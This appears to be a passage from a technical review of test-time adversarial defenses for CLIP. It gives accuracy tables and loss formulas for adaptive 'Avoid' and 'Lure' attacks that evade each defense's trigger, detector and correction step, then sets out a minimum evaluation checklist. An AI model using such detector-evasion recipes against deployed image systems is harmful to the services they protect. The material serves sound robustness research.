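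Researchers knew about these problems before anyone used test-time defenses on CLIP. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner warned that "obfuscated gradients" can give a false sense of security. Xing and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Francesco Croce and colleagues as evidence that specially designed attacks can get around test-time defenses.

### The published tests

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents BaP, a defense that uses a deliberately implanted backdoor to detect attacked images. The table compares BaP with the defenses already described, using the stronger of two adaptive attacks for TTC and ATAC.

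| Defense | What the attack takes into account | Test | Robust accuracy, defense-unaware attack | Robust accuracy, defense-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | trigger and counterattack | 6 datasets, 10 steps at 4/255 | 16.5% | 1.1% |
| ATAC | views, trigger and correction | 6 datasets, 10 steps at 4/255 | 79.7% | 7.7% |
| BaP | edited weights and detector, but not the correction | ImageNet, 10 steps at 1/255 | 39.6% | 27.2% |
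| Drift-gated TTC | undefended CLIP only | 8 datasets, 100 steps at 4/255 | 69.6% | none reported |
| ReACT-CLIP | undefended CLIP only | 12 datasets, 10 steps at 4/255 | 61.0% | none reported |

The TTC and ATAC figures are averages of the six dataset results. They differ by up to three points from the averages that Su and Balogh report.

### Attacking the counterattack

The appendix to the TTC paper describes how an attacker might break the defense, but Xing and colleagues report no accuracy for this attack. TTC turns an image $x$ into a counterattacked image $\varphi(x)$, so the attacker should raise the loss of $f(\varphi(x+\delta))$. To make this manageable, they approximate the whole counterattack by its starting noise $\delta^0$ and one gradient step of size $\eta$:

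$$\varphi(x)\approx x+\delta^0+\eta\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\|f(x+\delta^0)-f(x)\|$$

This expression already contains a gradient, so an exact attack has to differentiate the encoder twice. The expression also leaves out TTC's trigger, which starts the counterattack only if random noise barely moves the embedding.

Su and Balogh carried out the missing test and included the trigger. At each step, they estimated the embedding's drift from 40 noisy copies of the image and replaced the hard threshold with a steep but smooth curve. They tried two strategies:

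- The "Avoid" attack raises the drift so that TTC leaves the image almost alone.
- The "Lure" attack lowers the drift so that TTC does counterattack, and looks for a perturbation that still causes a wrong answer afterwards.

Avoid reduced TTC's average accuracy to 2.4%, and Lure to 1.1%. Avoid works because TTC adds only random noise when it skips the counterattack. In Xing and colleagues' tests, CLIP with such noise alone scored 0.06% at 4/255. Su and Balogh list a counterattack budget of 2/255 for their adaptive test, half the usual budget, which may have made TTC somewhat easier to break.

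Xing and colleagues also added TTC to adversarially fine-tuned encoders. At 1/255, this raised FARE's accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9% and TeCoA's from 26.5% to 29.1%. The attacker knew the fine-tuned weights but not that TTC was in use, so only the accuracies without TTC were measured against an attacker who knew the whole system. An adaptive attack might push accuracy with TTC below even those figures, because TTC changes the image by up to 4/255 and a Lure attack could steer that change to the attacker's advantage.

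### Attacking ATAC's correction

ATAC corrects an embedding only if five flipped or rotated views shift it in a similar direction. The views are always the same, so an attacker can differentiate through them without averaging over any randomness.

Su and Balogh attacked their own defense, ATAC, with the same two strategies. Avoid is meant to make the shifts disagree so that ATAC doesn't correct the embedding. Lure makes them agree and then exploits the correction. Average accuracy fell from 79.7% to 24.6% under Avoid and to 7.7% under Lure. The difference was particularly large on OxfordPets, where accuracy was 45.8% under Avoid and 10.8% under Lure.

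They suggest that Avoid does worse because pushing an embedding away from its true class tends to make the shifts agree, an effect that Avoid has to suppress and Lure doesn't.

Su and Balogh call ATAC's remaining 7.7% robustness "nontrivial". On the same six datasets and at the same budget, they measured 7.6% for PMG-AFT, an adversarially fine-tuned encoder. ATAC's advantage of more than 70 points over PMG-AFT disappears once the attacker takes ATAC into account. ATAC's clean accuracy is still much higher, 57.3% against 34.1%, so it would be the better of the two if its 7.7% held up under stronger attacks. Both are far less robust than the adversarially pretrained ΔCLIP, which kept 56.3% at this budget, though on different datasets.

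The 7.7% accuracy could well fall further, because the adaptive attack ran for only ten steps. The accuracies under this attack are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests that Su and Balogh used about 240 images per dataset, enough to establish such a large drop. Attacking an image takes 0.65 seconds against ATAC and 0.15 against TTC, which they count as an advantage of ATAC. The extra time is little protection, because an attacker could easily run a hundred times as many steps on an important image.

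### Hiding from BaP's detector

BaP changes the weights of one layer of CLIP's image encoder. Wang and colleagues first measure how attacks shift the layer's inputs on average, and derive from this a trigger direction $t$ in which clean images have little activity. They then choose an output direction $y$ and change the layer's weights from $W$ to

$$W'=W+\frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\|t\|^2}$$

For an input $h$, the layer now adds $y\,(t\cdot h)/\|t\|^2$ to its output. If the output along $y$ exceeds a threshold, BaP counterattacks the image for two steps, then moves it one step back towards the features of clean images. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy under a 1/255 attack from 0.0% to 39.6%.

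Their adaptive attack raises the classification loss while keeping the detector's reading $p$ below its threshold $\tau$. With a weight $\beta$ on the second aim, it maximises

$$L(f'(x+\delta),y_{\text{true}})-\beta\max(0,\ p(x+\delta)-\tau)$$

where $f'$ is CLIP with the edited layer.

| Weight on avoiding the detector (β) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without BaP | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
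| Accuracy with BaP | 39.6% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.7% |

A small weight doesn't hide the image well enough, while a large one makes the attack cause fewer errors. An attacker could run all four versions and keep whichever works on a given image, so the 27.2% is an overestimate.

The attack also doesn't account for BaP's correction step. BaP doesn't change images it doesn't flag, and the attack at β = 0.1 leaves only 0.3% of images correctly classified without BaP. Nearly all of the 27.2% must therefore come from images that BaP still flagged and then repaired. A complete attack would also compute the loss after the repair, as Lure does for ATAC, and might need more than ten steps to suppress the detector's reading, which depends on only one output direction of one layer.

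### An EOT attack that isn't adaptive

Malik and colleagues tested their drift-gated defenses with both PGD and EOT-PGD. Switching from PGD to EOT-PGD lowered the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack only from 71.4% to 70.4% for drift-gated TTC, and from 73.2% to 70.6% when they also added R-TPT. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, so accuracy under attack fell by twice as much, about two points in the first case and five in the second.

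These small drops don't show that the defenses survive an attacker who averages over their noise. According to the paper, the attacks target undefended CLIP, which has no randomness to average over. An adaptive attack would have to include the defense's noise, gate and correction.

The gate itself suggests a simple first test. It leaves an image undefended unless strong noise $n$ moves the embedding by more than 0.85. An attacker could therefore maximise

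$$L(f(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_n\|f(x+\delta+n)-f(x+\delta)\|-0.85\big)$$

Any image that satisfies both aims goes straight to undefended CLIP, which misclassifies it. Malik and colleagues argue that ignoring the defense is appropriate because the gate uses noise only to detect attacks. But an attacker can target a detector as well as a correction. This attack would help show whether CLIP has many adversarial images with low drift, which is still unknown.

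### How much would a real attacker know?

The defenders reply that the standard test is realistic. Malik and colleagues assume attackers who use public pretrained models and are "unaware of the deployed defense", and *ReACT-CLIP* likewise assumes that attackers don't know about the user's own processing. An attacker can download CLIP's weights but usually can't see a company's image pipeline.

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker targets undefended CLIP if they post a perturbed image online and hope to fool any system built on the model. They don't know which systems will process the image, get no feedback and can't adapt to each one. If only a few users defend their systems, targeting undefended CLIP is also the best use of the attacker's effort.

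The assumption is weaker when many users adopt the same defense. The code for TTC, MAC and ReACT-CLIP is public, and the published thresholds stay fixed across datasets. An attacker who suspects a defense can design one attack against several likely defenses at once, as transfer attacks do with several surrogate models.

Attackers can also learn from the system's outputs, which are all that query-based attacks require, and possibly from its response times. BaP takes 3.75 milliseconds for a clean image and 57.37 for an attacked one, because it corrects only the images it flags. Someone who can submit images and time the responses might discover which ones were flagged, unless network delays hide the difference.

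Some attacks may succeed without any knowledge of the defense. Wang and colleagues tested defenses for LLaVA against M-Attack, the transfer attack that uses random crops. On a scale where LLaVA's captions of clean images score 100, M-Attack reduced the score to 21.1. TTC raised it only to 23.8 and BaP to 24.6. M-Attack's perturbation budget of 16/255 is four times that of either defense, which could explain much of the failure. Still, an attacker who makes a perturbation robust to ordinary image processing may defeat defenses that rely on the same processing.

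Defense-unaware accuracy therefore measures protection only against attackers who don't know about the defense. That protection is useful for filtering mass-produced adversarial images, but it isn't enough for content moderation or fraud detection, where the same people can try repeatedly and have a reason to study the system.

### A minimum test for a new defense

A credible evaluation needs at least the following:

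1. State what the attacker knows, including the weights, code, thresholds and distribution of any random choices. The main result should assume knowledge of everything except the random draws made for each image.
2. Compute the loss on the final output of the defended system. Differentiate through every step, and use a smooth approximation for any step whose gradient vanishes.
3. Average over the defense's randomness. Increase the number of draws, attack steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.
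4. Attack the detector in both directions, with one attack that avoids triggering it and another that triggers it and exploits the correction.
5. Add a defense-unaware attack and a query-based one such as Square Attack, and count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.
6. Attack every image that the defended system classifies correctly. *ReACT-CLIP* perturbs only images that undefended CLIP gets right, so any others that the defense happens to correct are never attacked.
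7. Check that accuracy never rises with the budget. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so a score well above guessing means the attack has failed.
8. Run equally strong attacks on an adversarially trained encoder, and report clean accuracy and processing time for both.
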